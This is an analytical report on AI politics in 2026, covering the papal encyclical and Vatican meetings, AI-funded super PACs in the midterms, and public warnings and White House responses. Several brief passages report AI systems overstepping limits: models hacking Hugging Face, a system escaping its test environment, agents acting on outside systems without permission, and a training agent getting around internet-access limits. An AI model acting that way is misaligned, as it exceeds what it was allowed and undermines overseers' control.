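### Anthropic at the launch

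Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke when Leo presented the encyclical at the Vatican, and Leo thanked him by name. Olah welcomed the criticism of his industry and said there was "a real possibility" that AI would replace human labour on a very large scale. He asked religious communities, scholars and governments to watch the companies, and said the world needed "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend".

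Some people objected that the invitation looked like a papal endorsement of one company. Anthropic was suing the Trump administration over the Pentagon ban at the time. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so an appearance beside the pope had commercial value too. Brian Boyd, who works with religious groups for the Future of Life Institute, compared the event to a papal audience with a head of state, which is not an endorsement. He also praised Anthropic's "genuine goodwill and integrity". Boyd's institute wanted the Vatican as an ally and organised a meeting with it five months later, so he had a reason to defend the Vatican's choice of guest.

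Little in Magnifica Humanitas favours Anthropic. Leo repeatedly criticises the concentration of power and data in a few private hands and asks for outside regulation, which would apply to Anthropic as much as to its rivals. But many more people saw the pictures than will read the encyclical, and Anthropic was the only developer in them. The Vatican could have avoided most of the criticism by inviting two or three developers.

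The appearance does not seem to have helped Anthropic in court. Judges in Washington upheld one of the Pentagon's designations in September, four months after the launch.

### Praise from Vance and a warning from Sacks

JD Vance, the most senior Catholic in the US government, called the encyclical profound. He told NBC News the day after the launch that if humanity gets through the AI age successfully, it will be largely because the pope and the Church provided moral leadership, according to *Vance hails Pope Leo’s AI encyclical as ‘profound’* (2026). He also said that moral principles never change but people have to apply them to new circumstances.

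Vance's praise for the encyclical was generous, particularly from a politician who had clashed with the Vatican over migration. But Leo had asked for laws, and for a political system that "does not abdicate its responsibility". Vance instead gave the Church the job of thinking through the moral questions, and his praise did not commit him to doing anything Leo wanted.

David Sacks engaged more directly with the argument in a post on X. According to MRC Free Speech America, a conservative advocacy group that agrees with him, he praised Leo's attention to human dignity, then warned about state surveillance, which he called "the real alignment problem". The group's vice-president, Dan Schneider, said the Biden administration had already shown what government control of technology companies looks like.

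Sacks had a point, because Leo writes at length about power in private hands. But Sacks's warning, like Thiel's about emergency powers, applies to some measures much more than others. It hardly applies to the independent oversight Leo wants, since an auditor who reads a company's safety tests gains no power over citizens.

Leo also worries about governments. In October he warned that when officials put someone on a target list or in a border control database, they may reduce that person to "a mere data point". Sacks himself served in a government that wanted Anthropic to drop its restriction on domestic surveillance. He and Leo agree about the danger of surveillance more than Sacks's post suggests, but they disagree about whether AI laws would increase it.

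### The Vatican's new commission

Leo also created a commission on AI in May 2026 to coordinate the Vatican's own work. *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, 2026) describes the first meeting, on 17 June. That dicastery, or Vatican department, leads the commission for its first year. The members came from four departments, including those for doctrine and communication, and three academies.

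The commission first planned to list the Vatican's existing AI projects, collect subjects to work on, and perhaps write guidelines for using AI inside the Vatican. Its members also thought a website might be useful. The commission can help the Church speak consistently and can give scientists and companies someone to talk to, but it will not supervise anyone outside the Vatican.

### Nobel laureates at Castel Gandolfo

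From 14 to 16 July the Vatican hosted the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War in the gardens of the pope's summer residence at Castel Gandolfo. More than 200 people attended, and the organisers said the encyclical had inspired the event (Adibuah, 2026, *Pope's encyclical sparks Vatican summit on AI, nuclear disarmament*). According to Salesian Bulletin's *War and AI* (2026), the attendees included 30 Nobel laureates, 30 former heads of state and government, and staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The presence of several developers made it hard to accuse the Vatican of favouring one.

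Cardinal Silvano Tomasi told the participants that nuclear threats had returned to international politics while arms control was weakening. He cited the encyclical's choice between building a new Babel, where people worship technological power, and rebuilding Jerusalem, where technology serves everyone. The meeting ended with a Rome Declaration on AI, nuclear and autonomous weapons, which the organisers described as a set of principles and guidelines.

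Former presidents can speak more freely than serving ones, but they can no longer sign a treaty or order an inspection. The guests were therefore better suited to drafting principles, of which the Vatican already had plenty, than to getting governments to adopt them.

### Leo's remarks on losing control

In August Leo began to sound more like the safety advocates. In an audience on 28 August, he said the speed of AI development made him ask whether "we will be able to control these machines" and whether humanity might become a victim of its own inventions, according to Gulf Coast Catholic's *Pope Leo XIV Warns Against Entrusting Human-life Decisions to Machines*. On 24 September he told the Pontifical Academy of Sciences that scientists should anticipate the dangers of AI, according to Aleteia's *The future of science according to Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Dulle's *Pope Leo is not 'in panic mode'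 about an A.I. catastrophe* (2026) reports that four days later, on a flight back from France, he told reporters he was not "in panic mode" about a catastrophe but that "we can't just sit back".

These remarks are short, and a question in a speech carries much less authority than a paragraph in an encyclical, but they show that Leo was thinking about loss of control by the end of the summer. The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July may have contributed, though he did not mention it in the remarks quoted.

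Safety advocates had also been looking for religious allies. In June the Future of Life Institute's project on traditional religions brought computer scientists, policy experts and leaders of several faiths together in Washington to discuss the encyclical. *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together* (Vish and Khan, 2026), written by two attendees from a security think tank, singles out Leo's call for "digital sobriety". The institute gains a great deal if a pope repeats its arguments, so it is as much an interested party as Anthropic was at the launch.

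### The meeting of 30 October

The Future of Life Institute and the Pontifical Academy for Life held a meeting at the Vatican on 30 October. The guests included the physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. They met the Vatican's new commission and discussed how to keep increasingly autonomous systems under human control, who is responsible when a machine helps make a decision, and how to turn ethical principles into enforceable rules.

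Russell described the danger that Leo had left out of the encyclical. According to 24 Chasa, he said the leading developers want to build superhuman machines and admit a high probability that everyone on Earth will die if they succeed. He wanted them to build systems that stay under human control instead. Tegmark said the Vatican could help put AI on a better path with "strong moral leadership". Catholic Culture used the phrase in its headline, *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI*.

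Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* lists the main points of Leo's own speech that day:

1. The future of AI is not predetermined.
2. Machines are tools, not persons.
3. People must never delegate certain decisions.
4. AI must serve the common good.
5. The world needs institutions, especially international ones, that can put known principles into practice.

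None of the five is about extinction. On the second point, Leo criticised proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personhood, because people who were harmed might then face "a faceless entity" instead of a responsible company. This is a good argument against making a model liable in place of its developer, but it does not settle whether an AI system could ever have interests of its own, a possibility Leo rejects on other grounds.

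He stressed the last point most. Newsday's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes him asking for "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability", so that people can challenge decisions about AI and get a remedy for harm. Aleteia's *Armes autonomes, droit des robots* (2026) interprets the speech as a strong plea for worldwide regulation.

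Paolo Benanti, the friar who had called Thiel a heretic in March, said people had agreed on the principles for years. The scientists were now asking for binding rules, institutions that could check on developers, and a named person responsible for every decision made with a machine's help. These demands are also a fair criticism of the Rome Call, which meets none of them.

Leo called for international institutions at a meeting that the Future of Life Institute helped to organise. The institute probably influenced the occasion and some of the subjects more than the call itself, because popes have asked for such institutions for decades. John XXIII called for a public authority with worldwide reach in 1963, and Benedict XVI wrote in 2009 that the world urgently needed a "true world political authority". Benedict's statement is awkward for Thiel, who fears a world state and presents Benedict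 as something of an ally.

Leo has still not said what such an institution would do. It could inspect computing clusters, license developers or only publish reports, and governments would dispute each option. His October speech therefore gave safety advocates strong support for international oversight but did not endorse a particular design.

### The weapons talks in Geneva

In the October speech, Leo encouraged the states meeting in Geneva in November to move towards banning lethal autonomous weapons, according to Mediafax's *Papa Leon al XIV-lea, avertisment privind inteligența artificială*. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers.

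The convention's members decide by consensus, so one government can block a ban that all the others want. A papal appeal may encourage states that already support a ban, but a ban also needs the agreement of countries developing these weapons, and Leo has little influence over most of them. Even if the members agreed on new rules, those rules would bind only the states that accepted them.

Francis had made the same demand to the G7 in 2024, and campaigners had worked for a ban for more than a decade before the encyclical. If states ever agree to one, Leo will deserve some of the credit, but it will be hard to separate his contribution from that of Francis and the campaigners.

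### Did the encyclical change American policy?

On 21 May 2026, President Trump postponed the executive order that Sacks opposed, six days after Leo signed the encyclical but four days before its publication. Even if someone in Washington had seen an early copy, Trump was moving away from what Leo wanted. Trump said that too much regulation could slow progress and weaken America's position against China.

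Other measures came after the encyclical, but their sponsors had other reasons or had started earlier.

| Measure | Date | Evidence against a papal cause |
|---|---|---|
| Draft of the Great American AI Act | 4 June 2026 | Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and Trahan credited the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July 2026 | It grew out of the June draft, and one sponsor pointed to an AI system that had escaped its test environment |
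| SB 813, California's law on independent audits | Signed 9 September 2026 | Its author introduced it in February 2025, before Leo became pope |

The June draft was long and appeared only ten days after the encyclical, so most of it must have been written beforehand. SB 813 fits Leo's call for independent oversight well, but the bill predates that call.

None of this rules out a slower or less visible effect. A Catholic legislator may have voted for a bill partly because of the encyclical without saying so, and Leo's support may have made it easier for conservatives to back AI rules. The evidence of change in and around the Church is stronger. Since May, the Vatican has set up its commission, brought the leading developers and Nobel laureates together, and worked openly with a group that wants strict limits on AI.

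Vatican officials do not expect quick results. At an event on the encyclical in Geneva, Paul Tighe, a member of the AI commission, said that an encyclical continues its journey as communities receive it, interpret it and put it into practice, according to Vatican City State. *Rerum Novarum*, which Leo XIII published in 1891, had this kind of gradual influence. The American priest John Ryan used it in 1906 to argue for a living wage, and Congress passed a national minimum wage in 1938, 47 years after the encyclical appeared. If safety advocates are right about how fast AI is advancing, such slow influence would come too late to affect how frontier models are developed.

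## Super PACs in the 2026 midterm elections

In August 2025, less than two months after the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed pause on state AI laws, technology investors launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with more than $100 million in pledges. They wanted a Congress that would replace state rules with one light federal law. Groups that favored stricter rules soon set up their own networks, and by November 2026 the two sides had spent more than $70 million on races for Congress.

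### A plan borrowed from the crypto industry

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC network funded mostly by cryptocurrency companies and investors. Fairshake spent more than $133 million in the 2024 election cycle, a record for an industry-funded group, according to The Nation's *Crypto and AI-Funded Super PACs Are Metastasizing* (2026).

Donors to the crypto industry's super PAC network built a fund so large that every member of Congress would notice it. The network passed the money to two super PACs, one for each party, which bought advertisements that never mentioned crypto. Many of the candidates it backed were going to win anyway, which gave it an impressive record and friends in Congress. It also spent heavily against a few critics of the industry. According to The Argument, the theory was that anyone who opposed crypto could expect advertisements against them or for their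 opponents.

Fairshake's best-known target was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who lost his seat in 2024. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), Fairshake took credit almost immediately. Whether or not the claim was true, other senators who believed it had a reason to avoid a fight with the crypto industry, and Fairshake did not have to spend anything on them. But such a warning loses its force when the target wins, as Brown did in 2026, when he returned to the Senate despite the $64 million the industry spent to stop him.

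Leading the Future took staff from the crypto campaign too. Josh Vlasto, who runs Leading the Future with the Republican consultant Zac Moffatt, also worked as a spokesman for Fairshake, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*.

Advertisements funded by AI super PACs appealed to voters in both parties. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. In Utah, Leading the Future's Democratic arm told voters that Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's movement. In Texas, an advertisement for Chris Gober, whom the Republican arm supported, called him a "MAGA warrior". Public First, the largest network for stricter rules, also backed candidates in both parties. An AI-funded advertisement for one of them, the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy,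 quoted Trump's praise of her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, had collected more than 175 AI-funded advertisements by August. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that most did not discuss AI. Votes won with such advertisements are not evidence of what voters think of AI rules, but the winning candidates know who paid for the advertisements.

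Leading the Future began by backing candidates who were likely to win. Before the Texas primaries in March 2026, it spent $747,550 on Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann, another Republican. Trump had endorsed both, and both avoided run-offs by winning more than half the vote. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* contrasted them with Public First's three Texas candidates, who all went to run-offs. Public First passed up easy wins to spend where its money might change the result.

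### The networks and their known donors

| Network | Main known donors | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, with Think Big for Democrats, American Mission for Republicans, and Building the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | One light federal law that overrides state AI laws |
| Public First, with Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans | Anthropic, $40 million to the linked nonprofit; Dario Amodei, $1 million | Binding rules for frontier developers |
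| Guardrails Alliance | AI-industry employees and unions of teachers and professors | Make AI-industry money a political liability |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic donors | Make Democrats the party that stands up to the AI industry |
| American Technology Excellence Project | Meta | Resist AI regulation in the states |

Leading the Future depended on very few donors. Its main committee had received $75.98 million by 14 October, according to Libnanews' *Demokratisches Primat von 2028* (2026). Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave about $75 million of that. Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president, and Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, helped found the network. OpenAI stresses that the company and the network are independent of each other.

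The network had announced $140 million in commitments, according to NDTV Profit, so a large part of the promised money never reached the main committee. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, which is one of the clearest examples of successful pressure in the campaign. Ron Conway, an investor and the only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. The network reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026 (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

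Democratic donors also had reason to doubt that the network was neutral between the parties. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to support candidates who want to regulate AI. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reported that Meta had launched its own super PAC at about the same time, partly to counter state AI regulation. By August 2026, AI companies had put more than $20 million into state races, mostly from Meta and Google. State races were a sensible place for Meta to spend, since most binding AI laws come from the states.

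### Money without a donor's name

Both camps used nonprofits that do not have to name their donors. Public First Action, the nonprofit behind Public First's super PACs, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The public does not know who gave much of the rest.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has said the nonprofit may not spend the company's money on elections. The gift still helps the campaign, because a group with both restricted and unrestricted money will spend the restricted money on research and issue advertising and save the rest for elections. If the group obeys the restriction, its campaign money must have come from somebody else, often a donor whom voters can't identify, even though the network asks AI companies to be more transparent.

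Leading the Future also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, which can run issue advertisements without disclosing its donors. The super PAC's largest donors are public. But the network also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept. A watchdog alleges that this violates federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

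### Alex Bores in New York

Leading the Future chose to make an example of its opponent Alex Bores, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. The district is heavily Democratic, so the primary was likely to decide the seat. An early advertisement against him argued that AI laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to WKAR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026).

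Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, spent $8.3 million against Bores, and Public First's Democratic arm spent about $15 million for him, according to a CNBC analysis summarised in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Fortune (2026), which included allied groups, counted $19 million for him. His supporters outspent the network attacking him by roughly two to one, but he lost the primary on 23 June with 35% of the vote to Micah Lasher's 39%.

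The margin was small enough that the attacks could have decided the race. If they moved just over 2% of voters from Bores to Lasher, Bores would have won without them. But the attacks also brought Bores attention and a lot of money, so he might have done worse without them.

Early polls can't settle this because interested parties paid for them. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported that Public First's March poll had Bores in first place with 20%, while Leading the Future's had him at 11%. A rival candidate's poll also had him at 11%. Measured from any of these polls, his support rose by at least 15 points while Leading the Future was attacking him, though the attacks may have slowed his rise.

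Leading the Future spent more than $8 million opposing Bores, but Lasher promised to pursue the same AI agenda, and by October he had endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

The attack could still have worked as a warning to legislators elsewhere. A state senator thinking of sponsoring an AI bill now knows that doing so might keep her out of Congress. Public First tried to weaken that threat by showing that it would defend people like Bores, but it can't spend $15 million on everyone who sponsors a bill. In New York, Transformer reported that Governor Hochul was considering a weaker RAISE Act soon after the first advertisements ran. She insisted on changes before she signed it in December, but she was also hearing from the industry directly, so the timing is poor evidence that the advertisements influenced her.

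### The Senate race in South Carolina

On 16 September 2026 Leading the Future announced $2 million in support for Republican Senate candidates in Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina and South Dakota, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. All four states usually elect Republicans, and Trump won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024, so the network probably expected more easy wins.

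Darline Graham, the Republican senator, was at risk of losing her seat. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC that promotes data centres, spent $4.8 million supporting Graham in the last weeks of the campaign. She lost with 46.5% of the vote.

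Graham might have lost by more without the advertisements. The margin in South Carolina moved more than 18 points towards the Democrats in two years, and $4.8 million was unlikely to reverse a change of that size. The network also seems to have spent more as her chances fell, and in such races heavy spending goes with defeat even if every advertisement wins votes.

The money may also have hurt her, because spending by a committee that promotes data centres made the nickname "Data Center Darline" easier to believe. Nobody has published a poll that could separate this effect from the national swing to the Democrats.

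### What each spending total counts

Published totals for the two camps differ by tens of millions of dollars, mainly because they count different things.

| Count | For lighter rules | For stricter rules | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer's tracker on 6 November, in Gage | $27.9 million | $44.4 million | Independent expenditures by all AI-focused super PACs in each camp |
| CNBC on 20 October, in UA.News | About $34 million | $39 million | Independent expenditures in primaries and general elections |
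| NDTV Profit after the election | At least $54 million | More than $63 million | Leading the Future and Public First only, with no breakdown |

Trackers of super PAC spending add up the independent expenditures that the groups report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). These totals leave out salaries, polling, most issue advertising by nonprofits, and spending in state races. For example, no federal tracker would count the over $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida.

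The figure of $54 million is close to the $52.16 million that Leading the Future's main committee had paid out by 14 October. Of that, $47 million went to other committees, and the main committee reported no independent expenditures of its own. Adding these transfers to the other committees' advertising spending would count the same money twice. For example, if the main committee sends $1 million to Think Big, which spends it on television advertising, the two committees report a total of $2 million in payments for $1 million of advertising.

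The $63 million total comes from Public First itself and could include issue advertising or grants to allies, such as the $3 million it gave to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047. Without a breakdown, there is no way to tell how much went to influencing votes in federal races.

The $27.9 million for lighter rules is almost certainly too low. Three weeks earlier, Transformer had put Leading the Future's spending at $28.4 million, and a running total should not fall. The tracker also showed only $3.2 million for Graham, less than the figure in UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. According to the same article, TechCrunch counted $27.38 million from Leading the Future in the primaries alone. Stan cites a WIRED estimate of about $10 million in the general election, which would bring the total to about $37 million.

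Adding the tracker's $44.4 million for stricter rules gives roughly $82 million, close to the $79 million in a separate tracker run by Molly White. The groups for stricter rules therefore probably did spend more on federal candidates, but by about a fifth rather than the three-fifths that Transformer's figures suggest.

All these totals came out before the post-election reports due on 3 December. MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, filed its *FEC FORM 3X* (2026) that day, covering 15 October to 23 November, and other committees that report quarterly had to file reports for the same period. These reports can correct the figures for late advertisements and reveal late donors. For example, MAGA Inc.'s report shows that Andreessen and Horowitz each gave it $2.5 million, according to UA.News' *Суперкомитет Трампа потратил $471 млн на выборы в США* (2026). The reports will not list donors to Public First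 Action or Build American AI, and they leave out committees registered only with a state.

AI money was a small part of election spending by any of these counts. Political advertisers spent more than $12 billion over the two years, so $79 million is less than 1% of that. Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million.

### Why win rates mislead

Each group could claim a good record after the election. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, of whom 41 won, with two races still uncalled. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together together opposed 11 candidates, all of whom lost.

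Leading the Future's 85% win rate is due in large part to safe seats. Gage counts three competitive general-election races that the group chose to enter, and it lost all three: Graham's, and House races in Montana and North Carolina. Its only winning candidate in a close district was Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat whom it had helped in the primary. White found the same pattern for Fairshake, which in 2026 won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

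Democrats had a very good year, and candidates' party affiliation explains most of Public First's record. Gage names nine of the group's better-known candidates. All four Democrats won, and four of the five Republicans lost. In Florida, Public First had backed the Republican who lost to Moskowitz.

The record of 11 out of 11 counts Jon Husted, an Ohio senator, twice because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten candidates were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The exception was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against him and $300,000 for Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him. The national swing can't explain a Democrat's loss, so this race is better evidence of the group's influence than its other four, though it is only one race.

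PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) shows how strong the party effect was. HMP, the main super PAC for House Democrats, put 91% of its $275.8 million in general-election spending behind winners, while CLF, its Republican counterpart, put 4% of its $221.5 million behind winners. Differences in how persuasive their advertisements were could not plausibly explain so large a gap.

A fair comparison would start with each candidate's chance of winning before the money arrived. Suppose that 40 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates had a 97% chance and the other eight had an even chance. Without any effect from the money, it should expect about 43 wins:

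40 × 0.97 + 8 × 0.5 = 42.8

Its 41 wins would then be slightly worse than expected. If each of Public First's 17 candidates had an even chance, its 10 wins would be slightly better than the expected 8.5. On these invented chances, Public First did better relative to expectations, even though it won 59% of its races and the other network won 85%.

Luck could explain both results, though. The number of heads in 17 coin tosses typically differs from 8.5 by about two, so 10 wins is not unusual. The estimated chances would also have to account for the national swing, which many spring forecasts would have missed.

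Vote shares contain more information than wins about the effect of spending. In a hypothetical case, four Democrats backed by Public First gain an average of seven points on 2024, while Democrats in 30 similar districts without AI money gain an average of six. If gains usually vary by about three points between districts, the four-district average is uncertain by about 1.5 points, which is more than the one-point difference between the groups. Donors also choose candidates who seem promising, so even a clear difference might only show that they chose well.

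This makes most boasts about the general election worthless as evidence. Primaries are the best place to look for an effect, because the candidates belong to the same party and voters know less about them. In Montana, the loser of a Republican primary blamed his defeat on $877,000 in advertisements supporting his opponent, but he lost by 30 points, and a gap that large probably had other causes too. Most of the AI money went to primaries, which suggests that the networks also thought it would achieve more there.

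### Power bills, jobs and extinction

Voters were unhappy about AI in November 2026. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds said that AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also opposed the industry in 40 of 41 local measures on data centres across ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. The exact number is uncertain, because NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted to restrict data centres, but the industry lost heavily by either count.

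Much of this anger has little to do with existential risk. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) attributes opposition to data centres, which use a great deal of electricity, more to electric bills than to abstract fears. Kyle Morse of the Tech Oversight Project pointed to lost jobs, higher utility bills and public subsidies for data centres, according to *Γιατί το super PAC της AI δεν καταφέρνει να επηρεάσει* (newmoney, 2026). He thought these concerns made Fairshake's plan a poor fit for AI. Most people rarely deal with crypto, so they had no strong opinion for its critics to use, but they encounter AI all the time.

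A local vote on a data centre also concerns a different question from the one safety advocates raise. Someone who uses a chatbot every day and has never worried about extinction may still oppose the building because of noise and higher power bills. Someone who fears losing control of AI might vote the same way, and it is impossible to tell from the count which concern motivated voters. If the town rejects the data centre, the company can train the same model somewhere else.

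The exit poll has a similar problem. "Harm" could mean unemployment, scams, cyberattacks or human extinction. The questions also reminded people of a subject they might not have raised themselves. HR NEWS noted that polls before the election suggested voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes.

Some candidates did talk about the most extreme risk from AI. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who won a Senate seat in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI in October. Jon Ossoff, re-elected to the Senate from Georgia, said in his victory speech that technology billionaires were building bunkers while warning of human extinction. His line appealed to resentment of the rich at least as much as to fear of AI. These results show that candidates could mention extinction and still win in a good year for Democrats, but not that mentioning it gained them votes.

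Safety advocates can still use the broader anger. A legislator who votes for safety tests because her constituents hate data centres helps pass the same law as one who fears human extinction. But she may lose interest if power bills fall, or settle for a law about electricity prices that does not regulate frontier models.

### How each side read the result

Carson, of Public First, called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". His claim had some support, since his network had helped both Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, and Wiener win House seats. But most of the Republicans it backed lost, which is a problem for a network that wants both parties to support AI rules. Guardrails Alliance aimed instead to make AI money "politically toxic", and Gomez's defeat furthered that aim.

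After his own loss, Bores said that allying with the worst parts of the AI industry was "kryptonite for a campaign". Hashim and Irwin argued before the vote that Leading the Future had misjudged what was coming. It had supported overriding state laws without an equivalent federal standard, and a series of AI incidents then made that position very hard to defend. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

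Leading the Future called the election part of a "multi-cycle effort" and said it would return in 2028. It still had more than $20 million. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". This is a better argument than the win rate, because a group that wants to stop a strict law needs only 41 senators. Allies in safe seats can help block such a law and tend to stay in Congress for a long time.

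The candidates Leading the Future helped may not do what it wants, especially if they were already sure to win when its support arrived. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support, stressed "American innovation and competitiveness" after the election. But McAdams, one of the network's top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails, and Donalds came out in favour of state AI regulations that its funders oppose. The network also spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

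As far as public evidence shows, this spending has not yet changed any federal AI law, but along with other outside money it has affected the rules of campaigning. In November the Democratic National Committee presented a rule for its 2028 presidential primary requiring candidates who want to take part in official debates to denounce certain advertisements by super PACs and 501(c)(4) nonprofits. The committee can't stop the groups from running the ads.

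## Public warnings and the White House response

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the 2023 extinction statement, which made no demand, but they did not sign this one.

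The institute looked for signatories outside the industry instead. Besides Hinton and Bengio, they included Prince Harry and Meghan, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Paolo Benanti, the friar who advises the Vatican on AI. The list was hard to dismiss as the work of one party or company, but it is weak evidence about the danger itself, because signatories such as Prince Harry know no more than most people about how soon superintelligence might arrive.

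Eleven months later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in Congress to ban superintelligent AI, and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced one in the British Parliament. Neither has become law. The statement may have made a ban easier to propose, but the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, better explains Casar's support, since thezvi credits it with convincing him.

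### Google's employees and Trump's own supporters

More than 600 Google employees signed an open letter in the spring of 2026 asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. They argued that the contract's broad language left few enforceable limits on what the Pentagon could do with Google's AI. According to Lau and Frame's *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Google was nevertheless among the eight companies whose agreements for "lawful operational use" the Pentagon announced in early May. Anthropic was not among them, having refused similar terms. Pichai had just seen what happened to a competitor that refused, and that probably worried him more than the letter did.

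In May a coalition of pro-Trump conservative groups led by Humans First also wrote to the president, asking for an executive order to require safety tests before developers release frontier models. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists among the signatories Bannon, the Tea Party activist Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, and dozens of pastors and regional activists. The signatories compared powerful models to nuclear material and aircraft, which nobody may sell or fly without official checks, and wrote that the companies could not be trusted to police themselves.

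Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute also signed. The institute had organised the October statement and would help organise the Vatican meeting of October 2026, so royalty, populists and churches did not all arrive at the subject independently. Counting the appeals therefore exaggerates how many separate groups were making them, though the connection doesn't make any of them insincere.

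The White House was already drafting an order for a voluntary review of new models when the letter appeared. Trump did not order compulsory tests. Officials told reporters that the draft reflected growing anxiety about national security, increased by a briefing Anthropic had given senior officials in April about its newest model. That private briefing is therefore more likely than the public letter to have prompted the order.

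### September 2026

Over the summer, AI agents repeatedly acted on outside computer systems without permission, which made the next warnings more persuasive than earlier ones.

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested, two months before Anthropic's record stock market listing. Giving up those shares shows that he believed the warning, though other researchers with the same information stayed. Robert O'Callahan later left Google for a similar reason. He said his team was designing chips to make AI much faster when he thought it was already progressing too fast.

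On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed unilaterally to bringing in the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that frontier development needed pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

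Amodei had more to gain than Coxon. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and one of the leading companies would keep its position if everyone slowed down together. But part of the proposal would work against Anthropic, because embedded evaluators would see things the company might prefer to hide.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models later that month, probably because of an incident on 20 September. Press Trust of India reported that the pause was triggered when an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe the pause alongside OpenAI's pledge to slow down. Amodei's essay may have made the pause less embarrassing, but its influence is clearer on the idea of embedded evaluators. Lori Trahan proposed them for the largest developers in her essay of December 2026,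 less than three months after Amodei did.

Amodei and Altman also repeated the warning in a briefing to the United Nations Security Council on 23 September. The council can adopt binding resolutions, but the United States and China can each veto them, and Trump did not want an international body to govern AI. In the same month, 20 governments and the European Union adopted *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, according to Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026) in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*. As its title suggests, the document is an appeal, not a treaty.

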